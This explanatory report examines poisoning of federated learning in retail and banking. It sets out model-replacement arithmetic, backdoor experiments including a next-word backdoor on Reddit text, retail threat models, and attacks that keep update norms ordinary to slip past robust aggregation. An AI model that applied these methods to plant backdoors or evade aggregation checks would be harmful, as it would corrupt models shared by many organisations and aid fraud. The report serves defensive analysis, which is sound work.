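# Poisoned updates from compromised nodes in federated learning, and how to bound and check them

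## How stores and regions train one model together

Federated learning trains a single model on data that stay with several separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes into one improved model and sends it back to the owners. Banks and retailers are interested in federated learning because it lets them learn from records that they cannot, or would rather not, put in one place.

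The method is appealing because the server never sees the training records, but this also means the server cannot directly tell whether a participant trained honestly. Anyone who controls one participant's machine can send an update that damages the model, and every other participant then receives the damaged version. Security researchers call this poisoning. The main defences limit the size of each update, inspect updates before accepting them, combine them with a formula that resists outliers, and test the resulting model.

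In a retail group, each participating store, franchisee or regional office is a node. The central server is the coordinator. All nodes train and use the same model, called the shared model, and each node sends a list of parameter changes, called its update.

### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard recipe come from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed training on mobile phones without collecting the data on them. Their method, federated averaging (FedAvg in the technical literature), remains the usual starting point. One round runs like this:

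1. The coordinator sends the current parameters of the shared model to every node taking part.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data, in many small steps. Every step shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on a batch of local records.
3. Each node subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended with. The difference is its update, which it sends to the coordinator.
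4. The coordinator takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the shared model.

In symbols:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_k - w_t$$

Here $t$ is the round number, $w_t$ is the list of the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, and $K$ is the number of nodes taking part. After local training, node $k$ has parameters $w_k$, and its update is $\Delta_k$. Node $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ training records held by all the nodes, so its weight in the average is $n_k/n$. Because the weights add up to one, the average of the $w_k$ is exactly $w_t$ plus the average of the $\Delta_k$. Some systems have nodes send complete sets of parameters instead of updates, which gives the same result.

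The rounds serve a common goal, which Turazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Federated Learning for Sustainable Retail*, write as

$$\min_w f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the error of a model with parameters $w$ on the data of node $k$. A store with twice the records counts twice as much. Some systems give every node the same weight, $1/K$, whatever its size. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PA-CFL*, average that way across sales regions.

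Nodes send far less traffic when each takes many steps before it reports. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronized stochastic gradient descent, in which the nodes report after every step. However, each node also drifts towards parameters that suit its own customers. A ski resort's shop and a beach kiosk will send rather different updates even when both are honest, because their data differ. This difference in data, called heterogeneity, complicates almost every defence.

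### The norm and direction of an update

An update is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, but two are enough to show the geometry.

Suppose the shared model's two parameters are $(2.0,\ 1.0)$. Node A trains and ends at $(2.6,\ 1.8)$, so its update is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for A is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. Node B sends the update $(1.2,\ -0.5)$, whose norm is $\sqrt{1.44 + 0.25} = 1.3$. The direction of an update is the update divided by its norm. Both updates increase the first parameter, but A's increases the second while B's decreases it, and the angle between them is about 76 degrees.

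With equal weights, the average is $(0.9,\ 0.15)$ and the shared model moves to $(2.9,\ 1.15)$. The average has a norm of about 0.91, smaller than that of either update, because the updates' second entries have opposite signs and largely cancel. If A had three times as many records as B, the average would be $(0.75,\ 0.475)$, which is closer to A's update.

An update's norm and direction can vary independently. The update $(6,\ 8)$ points in the same direction as A's but has ten times the norm, while $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$ has the same norm as A's but points the opposite way, so it cancels A's. A check on the norm alone would catch the first update but miss the second.

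### A few dozen organisations or millions of phones

Federated learning began with phones, and much of the older security research assumes that the nodes are phones. In this setting, called cross-device, there may be millions of nodes, each with few records, and the coordinator samples a small number of nodes for each round. If it samples 100 phones out of a million, for example, each phone is picked about once every 10,000 rounds.

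Cross-silo training, or training among organisations, involves perhaps ten or fifty nodes, each with rich records, and normally all of them take part in every round. Puppala (2026), in *Federated Ensemble Forecasting Under Supply-Chain Market Volatility*, classes supply-chain forecasting as cross-silo rather than grouping it with training on phones, because the participants are few and may be separate legal entities. A retail group also fits this category. However, Turazza and colleagues call their system of 45 stores cross-device because the stores belong to one organisation.

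Having a small, fixed set of nodes both helps and hurts security. A coordinator with twenty nodes knows who they are, has contracts with them and can track each one's behaviour over months, provided it can see the individual updates. But a compromised store takes part in every round and contributes a sizeable share of the combined update, whereas a compromised phone is left out of most rounds. Results from experiments with sampled phones therefore may not hold for a store network.

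### Why a group would train this way

The simplest alternative is to copy all the data to one place, which usually gives a better model where it is lawful and acceptable. For example, five Singapore banks have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026).

McMahan and colleagues argued for leaving data where they are because the data are often sensitive and there is often too much to move. Puppala notes that businesses can also face contractual and regulatory exposure if they centralise transaction records, supplier terms or customer histories. A franchisee is a separate company and may have good reason not to show its sales and margins to the franchisor, let alone to the franchisee in the next town. Long and colleagues describe a small retailer that trades through a large platform and fears that the platform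 will use its data to compete with it.

An update can reveal something about the records it was computed from, even if the records themselves are never shared. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates.

### Fraud detection: trials, and products with the same label

The best-known project in payments belongs to Swift, the cooperative whose messaging network connects more than 11,500 financial organisations. Swift first convened ten institutions, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank, to test federated learning. Google Cloud then announced a test environment with synthetic data and twelve institutions, planned for the first half of 2025. Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* describes a design in which each bank would train on its own premises and send only what the model had learned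 to a central server managed by Swift. The Paypers reports that Rhino Health was to build the core platform and Capgemini was to integrate it.

On 15 September 2025, Swift (2025) reported that 13 banks had taken part in the trials and that the federated model was twice as effective as a model trained on one institution's data. According to the press release from the same day (Swift, 2025), the task was to find instances of known frauds after training on ten million artificial transactions. The announcements give only the ratio, so the share of frauds caught could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Artificial fraud also contains only the patterns that its designers put in. Swift said that it intended to run a second phase on real transactions with more participants, but it appears to have published no results from that phase.

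This experiment is separate from the fraud detection service that Swift sells. That service, which Swift (2024) announced for January 2025, centrally analyses pseudonymised data from transactions on Swift's own network, and banks do not send model updates.

Other projects use the word "federated" more loosely. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) began a pilot of a "federated AI model" with four banks in April 2025, but The Morning Standard's *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025) describes the banks as sharing insights from their fraud systems, which may or may not mean model updates. Free Press Journal's *NPCI pilots AI model to track stolen money in real time* reports on an NPCI pilot that follows stolen money from account to account, but does not mention federated learning. Feedzai (2026), a vendor, sells banks a fraud score and says that its "federated learning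 model" shares aggregated risk signals across its network. It claims to detect four times more fraud than rules-based approaches, a figure that comes only from the company. Anyone assessing such a product needs to know exactly what banks send to the centre, because poisoned updates are a threat if participants' updates change the shared model, while sending only scores or alerts carries different risks.

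### Sales forecasting: experiments on public data

Retail forecasting has two recent studies that come close to the situation of a store group, and they disagree about whether plain averaging works.

Turazza and colleagues used public weekly sales figures for 45 Walmart stores from 2010 to 2012. They trained the same simple neural network on each store's data alone, on all stores' data pooled, and across all stores by federated averaging. The federated model's error was lower than with training alone and slightly higher than with pooling. Federated training reduced over-forecasting, which leaves a shop with stock it cannot sell, by more than 5% on average and by more than 40% in some stores whose own models had been poor. Turazza and colleagues interpret this as less food waste, although the data record only each store's total sales and do not identify perishable goods.

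Their system also records a fingerprint of each new shared model on a blockchain, so a store can verify that it received the model the coordinator registered. This guards against tampering on the way to the stores, but not against a store that sends a harmful update, because the coordinator would average the update in and register a valid fingerprint of the damaged model.

Long and colleagues used DataCo, a public set of order data from a global e-commerce company, and treated 14 sales regions as nodes. Plain federated averaging did worse than training alone in all 14 regions, often by a factor of three. Their method, PA-CFL, groups the regions before training starts. Each region identifies the features of its data that matter most for predicting sales, adds random noise to that list for privacy, and sends it to the coordinator. The coordinator groups regions with similar lists, and federated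 averaging runs only within each group. At the lowest of the three noise settings tested, eight regions trained together and six trained alone. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), which give extra weight to large misses.

| Region | Trained alone | Averaged with all 14 | PA-CFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 18.01 | 60.93 | 11.19 |
| West of USA | 15.74 | 52.66 | 14.90 |
| Oceania | 19.12 | 42.43 | left out |
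| Western Europe | 26.31 | 74.46 | left out |

In the eight regions that trained together, the error was 5% to 38% lower than with training alone. This range is more useful than the figures in the paper's abstract, a 69% cut in RMSE and a 45% cut in mean absolute error, which match a single region, Eastern Asia, under a different grouping. The table row behind those figures cannot be right, because it shows a mean absolute error larger than the RMSE, which is mathematically impossible.

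Heterogeneity in the data most likely explains why the studies disagree. Turazza and colleagues say averaging suited their stores because the stores' data differed little. The DataCo regions differ a great deal. PA-CFL also flags any region left alone in its group as a potential attacker. In this experiment, it flagged six honest regions out of 14, including Western Europe, which had the largest sales. The paper reports no test with an actual attacker.

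Puppala's forecasting study has ten regional nodes, about the right scale. However, all the data are synthetic, and Puppala presents the results as a check of internal consistency rather than real-world validation. For recommendation models, which rank products for each shopper, researchers commonly replay public collections such as the MovieLens film ratings and treat every user as a node. This setup resembles the phone setting more than a chain of stores.

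### Four terms for attacks, and a group of twenty nodes

In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts a node's training data, for instance by relabelling fraudulent refunds as genuine, but the training software still runs as intended. In **model poisoning**, the attacker controls the training software and can send any update, even one that no data would have produced.

The other two describe the attacker's aim, and either aim can go with either way in. **Untargeted poisoning** aims to make the shared model's forecasts less accurate everywhere. A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, the fraud model works normally except that it approves every refund with a certain combination of amount and product code.

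The running example is an invented retail group with illustrative numbers. It has 20 nodes, a mix of stores, franchisees and regional offices. All 20 take part in every round with equal weight, so each update counts for 5% of the average. Equal weights also mean that the coordinator does not have to trust the record counts that nodes report. Most honest updates have norms below 2.

If all 20 nodes sent updates of norm 2 in the same direction, the shared model would move by 2. If the updates were at right angles to one another, it would move by only $2/\sqrt{20}$, about 0.45. When all nodes are honest, the shift falls somewhere between these values, depending on how closely the stores' updates align. A single node with an update of norm 2 contributes a shift of only $2/20 = 0.1$ per round, but the averaging formula does not limit the norm of a node's update.

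## What a single compromised node can do

Under plain averaging, an attacker who controls one node can move the shared model almost anywhere in a single round. The coordinator divides each update by the number of nodes, so the attacker multiplies the update by that number before sending it. Researchers call this model replacement.

### The arithmetic of model replacement

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the shared model's parameters by $D$. For a backdoor, the attacker finds $D$ by training a private copy on ordinary records mixed with records that teach the planted behaviour. In the running example, with 20 equally weighted nodes, the shared model becomes

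$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{20}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big)$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the attacker's update and the sum runs over the 19 honest nodes. Setting the result equal to $w_t + D$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = 20D - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \approx 20D$$

The attacker normally cannot see the honest updates and leaves them out. Late in training this matters little, because honest updates then mostly cancel.

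To move the model a distance of 5, the attacker therefore has to send an update of norm 100, about 50 times the norm of an honest one (these numbers are again illustrative). If each of the 19 honest nodes sends an update of norm 2, together they still push the model about 0.44 to 1.9 away from the attacker's target, depending on how closely their updates align.

An attacker with five nodes can split the change among them, with each sending an update of norm 20. A single node can instead send an update of norm 2 in the same direction for 50 rounds, which also shifts the model by a total of 5 unless honest training pulls it back. If the coordinator weights updates by record count, a node that overstates its records can produce the same shift with a smaller multiplier.

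### One attacker in one round

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model replacement and tested it on two tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, spread over 100 simulated nodes, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. Only the attacker had such pictures to train on.

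The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 users was a node, and 100 of them took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

In both tasks, a single attacker took part in a single round. The attack success rate, meaning the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Data poisoning alone, which used the same kind of backdoor data without multiplying the update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round. The image result rests on a narrow test of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures that the attacker had not trained on.

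The multiplier was 100 in both tasks. In the version of averaging that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, it equals $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, including those sitting out the round, and $\eta$ is a step size that the coordinator sets. When a coordinator simply averages the updates of all its nodes, $n/\eta$ is the number of nodes. An attacker who knows neither value can raise the multiplier each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared in the shared model. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact, since somewhat smaller ones still gave high success rates and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

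How long a backdoor lasted depended on the honest nodes' data. The backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than the one triggered by striped walls, probably because honest nodes had pictures that resembled green cars. One of the weakest backdoors, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds later. Persistence also depended on when the backdoor was inserted. Early in training, honest updates are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite the backdoor. Once the model has nearly converged, honest updates mostly cancel each other out and leave the backdoor in place. A retailer that keeps retraining a mature model every week would be in this more vulnerable state most of the time.

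After the attack, the success rate of the image backdoors fell and then rose again during rounds in which every node trained honestly. A reassuring test result soon after a suspicious round may therefore be misleading.

### Eight compromised nodes among 80,000

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested attackers who took part only when the coordinator happened to select them, and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On the image task, controlling 1% of the nodes worked as well as poisoning the data of 20% of them. On the word task, eight compromised nodes among 80,000 were enough for a 50% success rate.

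The paper's introduction says data poisoning would need 400 nodes to do the same, but its results section says 2.5% of the nodes, or 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many nodes as model replacement did.

The eight nodes had few chances to attack, because the coordinator selected 100 of 80,000 nodes in each round and would pick one of the eight about once in 100 rounds. A compromised store in the running example would take part in all 100 rounds, and its multiplier would be 20 instead of 100. But these were image and text models with no defence beyond averaging, so a 50% success rate on Reddit sentences doesn't reliably predict the rate for a refund model.

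Most backdoors in federated models fade if the compromised nodes do not take part regularly, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Attackers can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in the parameters that the model uses least. In a store group, the attacker can also renew the backdoor in every round.

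### Who might control a node

A threat model is a written description of the attackers a system has to withstand, covering who they are, what they want, what they can change and what they know. The claim "our defence stops poisoning" has no definite meaning without one, because a defence against falsified records may do nothing against an edited update.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their attacker four powers over a compromised node. The attacker can choose its training data, change how it trains, edit the result before sending it, and adapt all of this from round to round. The attacker cannot touch the coordinator's averaging or the honest nodes' training. Many real attackers would have only some of these powers. Applied to a retail group, the list might look like this:

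| Who | What they can change | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, including fraud rings | Records, through the purchases and refunds they make | Data poisoning without control of the node |
| Store employee with access to the till | Records, and any labels that the store assigns | Data poisoning |
| Franchisee who runs the store's server | Records, labels, training code and the update | Data or model poisoning |
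| Malware on a store server | Records if it can write to the database; code and the update if it has administrator rights | Data or model poisoning |
| Head-office administrator | Code and updates at many nodes, possibly the coordinator too | Model poisoning |
| Supplier of the training software | Training code at every node that installs it | Model poisoning at many nodes at once |
| Nobody: a faulty node | Anything, by accident | None intended |

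An attacker who can edit a node's update has much more freedom than one who can only falsify its records, such as an employee who mislabels refunds at the till. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no falsified record can make honest training code compute a slope of 500, but an attacker who edits the update can write 500 directly. This freedom makes model replacement possible.

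Some attackers also cannot control how their data is labeled. If the fraud labels come from the card issuer's records of disputed payments, a dishonest employee can create misleading transactions but cannot choose their labels. The NIST taxonomy calls an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

The supplier and the head-office administrator are difficult cases because they may also reach the coordinator. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates the powers of a participant from those of the server, which can change the shared model directly. If an attacker controls the coordinator, inspecting the nodes' updates achieves nothing. Even a supplier who reaches only the nodes could make all 20 misbehave together, leaving no honest majority to compare them with. Defending against these attackers requires controls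 on software releases and administrator accounts. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

A faulty node can do as much damage as a crude attacker. If a software change makes one store report sales in cents while the others report them in euros, its figures will be a hundred times too large. Forecasting models commonly train on squared error, where the size of each training step grows with the error, so the store could easily produce an update of norm 100. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, a coordinator looking for harmful updates cannot tell such a failure from an untargeted attack. Engineers call both "Byzantine", meaning that a component may misbehave in any way. But an attacker may disguise the next update to get past a new check, whereas a faulty node will not, and its owner will want to help fix it.

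### Writing the threat model with the NIST taxonomy

The rest of this report uses the standard vocabulary of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025), which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. A catalogue entry in the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still listed that edition in May 2026.

The NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes three attacker goals. Availability attacks, which include untargeted poisoning, stop people from getting useful service. Integrity attacks, which include backdoors, make the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. Privacy attacks extract information, and a compromised node might attempt one because it receives every version of the shared model. The taxonomy lists model poisoning as NISTAML.011 when it targets availability and NISTAML.026 when it targets integrity. Poisoning through a supplier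 is NISTAML.051.

Two of the six capabilities in the taxonomy, control of training data and control of the model, describe a compromised node. Control of the model explicitly includes sending malicious updates in federated learning. A software supplier has a third capability, control of source code. The other three are changing the inputs to a finished model, querying it, and the restriction on labels described above.

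A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. An attacker who controls a node is at least gray-box, because the coordinator sends the node the shared model's parameters, though not the other nodes' data. It is safer to assume that the attacker also knows the defence and its settings, since a franchisee may have read the technical documentation and malware may find it on the server.

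Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor poisoning as planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to inputs, which requires the attacker to control both. A threat model based on this definition would miss what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature that ordinary inputs can have. The striped cars and the pasta sentence are examples, since the attacker didn't need to alter the inputs. The refund backdoor in the running example is also semantic, because anyone can request a refund for the right amount and product code.

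For the invented group, the result could be as short as this:

- **Attackers:** a franchisee with administrator rights on the store's server, malware with the same rights, or a fault.
- **Number of nodes:** one, or all the nodes that share an owner or a local administrator.
- **Goals:** a less accurate shared model, or a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.
- **Access:** the records, labels, training code and update of the compromised node, in every round.
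- **Knowledge:** the shared model, the number of nodes, and the defence with its settings, but not the other nodes' records or updates.
- **Out of scope:** control of the coordinator or of the software supplier, which the group has to prevent by other means.

The number of nodes an attacker is assumed to control needs the most justification. A franchisee with four of the 20 stores controls 20% of the average, and a threat model that counts stores instead of owners would understate this attacker's share by a factor of four.

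### Do contracts and maintained software prevent this?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that model poisoning is impractical when the nodes are organisations. An attacker would have to break completely into a participant's systems and stay there for a long time, because the attacks adapt to each new round. They assume the participants are large corporations such as banks, which are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. Either several of them would have to collude in breach of contract, or one would have to hack another and risk prosecution. They don't consider the well-known data breaches counterexamples, because those were short-lived and stole information without changing the infrastructure.

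They therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' customers in this setting, and found it ineffective. Their whole study covers untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

This argument has considerable merit. Most intruders want money, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such deep access to a phone could instead steal logins, commit bank fraud or install ransomware. The same is true of a store server, so an intruder there would probably see little reason to study its forecasting model. Still, several of the argument's premises apply better to a bank than to a franchise.

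A franchisee who runs the server already has access to it. The argument depends mainly on the difficulty of breaking in, which this attacker does not face. The franchisee also needs no accomplices, because one node is enough to carry out the attack under plain averaging.

Some attacks also don't require the attacker to stay in the system for long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted their backdoors in one round. An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy slightly without being noticed does need many rounds. An attacker facing a good defence may also need many, but a group that relies on contracts instead of technical defences would not present that obstacle.

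It is reasonable to assume the software is professionally maintained if the franchisor owns the store servers, installs their updates remotely and withholds administrator rights from the franchisee. The assumption is probably wrong if each franchisee hires a local contractor and keeps the machine in a back room. Central maintenance also means that a single flaw can compromise all 20 stores running the same software, a risk that is lower for separate banks.

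Contracts give a franchisor leverage over franchisees, who could lose their business if caught cheating. But cheating is hard to catch, because a harmful update can look like a fault, and with secure aggregation the coordinator cannot see which node sent it. Contracts also give the franchisor no leverage over someone who controls a node through malware, since that person hasn't signed one.

A single compromised node also makes up a larger share of a small group. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 0.01% as a realistic upper limit on the share of nodes that a model-poisoning attacker controls. They note that controlling 25% of the users of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations, would mean controlling 250 million devices. In a group of 20, an attacker who controls one machine already has 5% of the nodes.

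Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of phone training to random selection, which a group of stores doesn't use. They also found that, under plain averaging, the shared model stops learning as soon as the coordinator selects even one model-poisoning node. Their attack just multiplies a harmful update by an enormous constant, such as $10^{20}$.

Neither team measured the security of store hardware, so this reasoning rests on how franchises operate, and a survey of actual store servers could strengthen or weaken it. The argument from contracts and maintenance looks fairly strong for company-owned stores under central management, but it looks weak for franchisees who administer their own machines and hardly applies to the software supplier. A group with even a few independent franchisees should assume that an attacker can make one node send any update.

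### The public record of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of real-world poisoning, none of them in federated learning. They also consider such attacks difficult to mount because the attacker needs some control over training.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and took it down within 24 hours after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let later malicious messages through. In another case, people submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. This caused VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, to misclassify that family.

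The list dates from March 2025 and is not presented as complete. Poisoning of a federated system could also go unnoticed or unreported. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack. The lack of a recorded incident is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it does count against claims that such attacks are common.

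In all three known attacks, the attackers sent messages, emails or files to a model that kept learning from whatever it received, without needing to compromise a training machine. The nearest equivalent in a retail group is a fraud ring that makes purchases and refunds to shape what the fraud model learns. This kind of data poisoning has happened outside federated learning, while model replacement, which can do far more damage from a single node, is so far known from experiments.

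## What poisoning does to fraud, forecasting and recommendation models

The experiments on model replacement used pictures and Reddit posts. A retail group would more likely train models for fraud, sales forecasts and product recommendations, and the evidence on these is uneven. Researchers have developed a family of attacks on recommendation models. The best forecasting experiments come from electricity networks. Fraud models have the least evidence, even though a poisoned one is probably the easiest of the three to profit from.

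### Fraud: letting one kind of refund through

An attacker profits whenever the fraud model approves a fraudulent transaction. The attacker can relabel confirmed frauds as genuine, which makes the shared model more likely to approve similar transactions, or plant a backdoor that affects only the refunds the attacker chooses. All 20 stores in the running example receive the same model, so a fraud ring can exploit either weakness at any of them.

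A fraud model typically gives each transaction a score and blocks those above a threshold. Relabelling fraudulent transactions as legitimate lowers the scores of similar ones, and part of the change falls on the parameters that feed the final score. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that relies on this. The coordinator picks a class it suspects an attacker has targeted and compares only the parts of the updates that feed that class. Updates from honest and compromised nodes then fall into separate clusters. The coordinator has to guess the class, which is easier for a fraud model with two classes than for an image model with ten.

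Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting a poisoned fraud model because fraud is rare. Suppose the group handles 100,000 refunds a month, of which 200 are fraudulent (all numbers illustrative). The model catches 160 frauds and wrongly blocks 300 genuine refunds, so it is right 99.66% of the time. A backdoor then makes the model miss 40 of the frauds it used to catch. Accuracy falls only to 99.62%, while recall, the share of frauds caught, drops from 80% to 60%. A model that approved every refund would catch no fraud but have an accuracy of 99.80%, higher than the original model's.

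Recall is the better measure, but it can also be misleading. Undiscovered fraud is recorded as a genuine refund, so a successful backdoor may not lower measured recall at all. The loss would appear later, in stock counts, disputed payments or an unexplained rise in refunds for one product.

### How much relabelling an attacker needs

Relabelling alone seems to be a weak attack unless the attacker holds most of the relevant examples. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested it on an image classifier, with an attacker who wanted circles classified as donuts. With one compromised node in ten, the attacker held only 31 of the 1,381 training pictures of circles, about 2%. The attack had little effect until it relabelled most of the circles. Its success depended on the share of circles relabelled rather than on the share of nodes the attacker controlled.

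The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites a similar result and attributes it to averaging, which dilutes one node's false labels with everyone else's correct ones. But the effect isn't always negligible. Xie and colleagues cite an older experiment on pictures of clothing in which false labels from 4% of the nodes cut recall on the attacked class by 10%.

Each node's share of each type of fraud is therefore the number to check for a fraud model. A store might hold 12 of the group's 400 confirmed frauds but 11 of the 15 that involve gift cards (again illustrative). Relabelling its 12 cases would barely affect fraud detection overall, but could remove most of the model's ability to detect gift-card fraud. In the work on rare examples that Xie and colleagues review, relabelling worked best when the attacker held most of those examples, and honest updates erased the effect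 as honest nodes came to hold more of them.

### Two compromised nodes in a group of ten

A power-grid experiment is closer in size to a store group. In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) trained a classifier on ten nodes with quite different data. The classifier sorts measured voltage signals into five types, such as normal signals, dips and brief disturbances. The attacker wanted one type classified as another, much like getting fraud classified as genuine.

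The coordinator measured the norm of each node's complete list of parameters, discarded the nodes with the largest and smallest norms, and averaged the rest. This stopped an older attack that enlarges the malicious model, except when three nodes were compromised and only six of the ten took part in each round. Zhang and Sikdar then designed an attack that keeps the norm ordinary:

1. The attacker generates artificial signals of all five types, using the shared model to judge whether they are convincing.
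2. The attacker trains an honest model on these signals to learn what norm an honest node would have.
3. The attacker trains the malicious model on a mix of real and artificial signals, with the target type relabelled and a penalty for any departure from the honest norm.

The attacker minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + |M_b - M_m|$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error on the relabelled data, $M_b$ is the norm of the honest model and $M_m$ that of the malicious one.

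With one compromised node, the malicious model passed the check in more than 70% of rounds, but the attack success rate stayed at zero because the honest models outweighed it. With two compromised nodes and six of the ten nodes taking part in each round, the success rate averaged 77% over 100 rounds. Accuracy on the other four types stayed above 99%. The attack was weaker when eight or ten nodes took part.

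Replacing the norm check with a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter separately, cut this attack's success rate with two compromised nodes to 20%. The attack failed completely when all ten nodes took part. However, an attack adapted from earlier work that targets the trimmed mean had an average success rate of 88% with three compromised nodes and six nodes taking part.

The failure of a single node is consistent with the results on model replacement, because this attacker could not enlarge the update without standing out. If success depends on the share of nodes compromised, two nodes in ten correspond to four in 20, and a single franchisee could own four stores. Zhang and Sikdar's attack was also easier to notice than a fraud backdoor would be. The attacked signals made up a sizeable part of the test data, so overall accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, whereas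 fraud is too rare for a backdoor to lower overall accuracy that much.

### A simulated fraud model under a sign-flipping attack

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) aims to represent fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. The paper carries journal dates from 2024 but appeared online in September 2026. It uses 12,000 synthetic records with 24 features and two classes. The smaller class, about 30% of the records, stands in for fraud. Nayak spread the training records unevenly over 20 nodes and made five of the nodes attackers.

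Each attacker trained honestly, then reversed the sign of its update and doubled it. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this attack is. If every honest node sent the same update $u$ and a share $f$ of the nodes attacked, the average would be

$$(1-f)\,u - 2f\,u = (1-3f)\,u$$

With 25% of the nodes compromised, the model still moves in the right direction but at a quarter of the normal speed, and with more than a third compromised, it moves backwards. Nayak's results roughly fit this pattern, although real honest updates differ from one another. With plain averaging, accuracy stayed near normal with up to about 20% of nodes compromised, but fell to 32% at 35%.

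Nayak tested DP-BR-FedAvg, which combines three defences. Each node clips its update to a norm of at most 3 and adds random noise for privacy. The coordinator then applies a trimmed mean, which discards the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values for each parameter. The table gives the results after 60 rounds. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is calculated from the other two rather than taken from the paper, and assumes that exactly 30% of the 2,400 test records (720) belong to the smaller class.

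| Setting | Accuracy | F1 | Cases caught, of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 0.841 | 0.722 | about 495 |
| Attack, plain average | 0.677 | 0.030 | about 12 |
| Attack, clipping and noise, plain average | 0.663 | 0.024 | about 10 |
| Attack, trimmed mean alone | 0.767 | 0.393 | about 180 |
| Attack, all three | 0.651 | 0.119 | about 57 |

A model that put every record in the larger class would have an accuracy of 0.70. Three of the four attacked models are less accurate, including the one with all three defences. That model catches about 57 cases out of 720 and raises around 175 false alarms, although its F1 score is four times higher than that of plain averaging, as Nayak emphasises. The trimmed mean alone catches three times as many cases, with about 20 false alarms.

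The noise is the likely cause. It has a standard deviation of 0.6 on every parameter, so on a model with only 25 parameters it would typically have a norm of about 3, which is the maximum norm of a whole clipped update. This blurs the differences that the trimmed mean uses to identify extreme values, and Nayak found that trimming helped less as the noise grew.

These figures are weak evidence about clipping on its own, because the main comparison always pairs it with noise. The paper also does not report the norms of the updates, so the bound of 3 may rarely have applied. Even where it did, clipping could undo only the doubling of an update, not its reversal.

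The simulation provides limited evidence about fraud. Real fraud is usually far rarer than 30%, the records contain no actual transactions, and the attack is designed to ruin the whole model rather than let one pattern of fraud go undetected. None of the experiments above planted a backdoor in a fraud model.

### Forecasting: small errors in a known direction

An attacker can profit from a forecast that is wrong in a predictable direction. A supplier sells more when the group over-forecasts demand for its products. A franchisee gains customers when the store in the next town runs out of stock. The attacker receives the same biased forecasts as everyone else, but knows to correct them.

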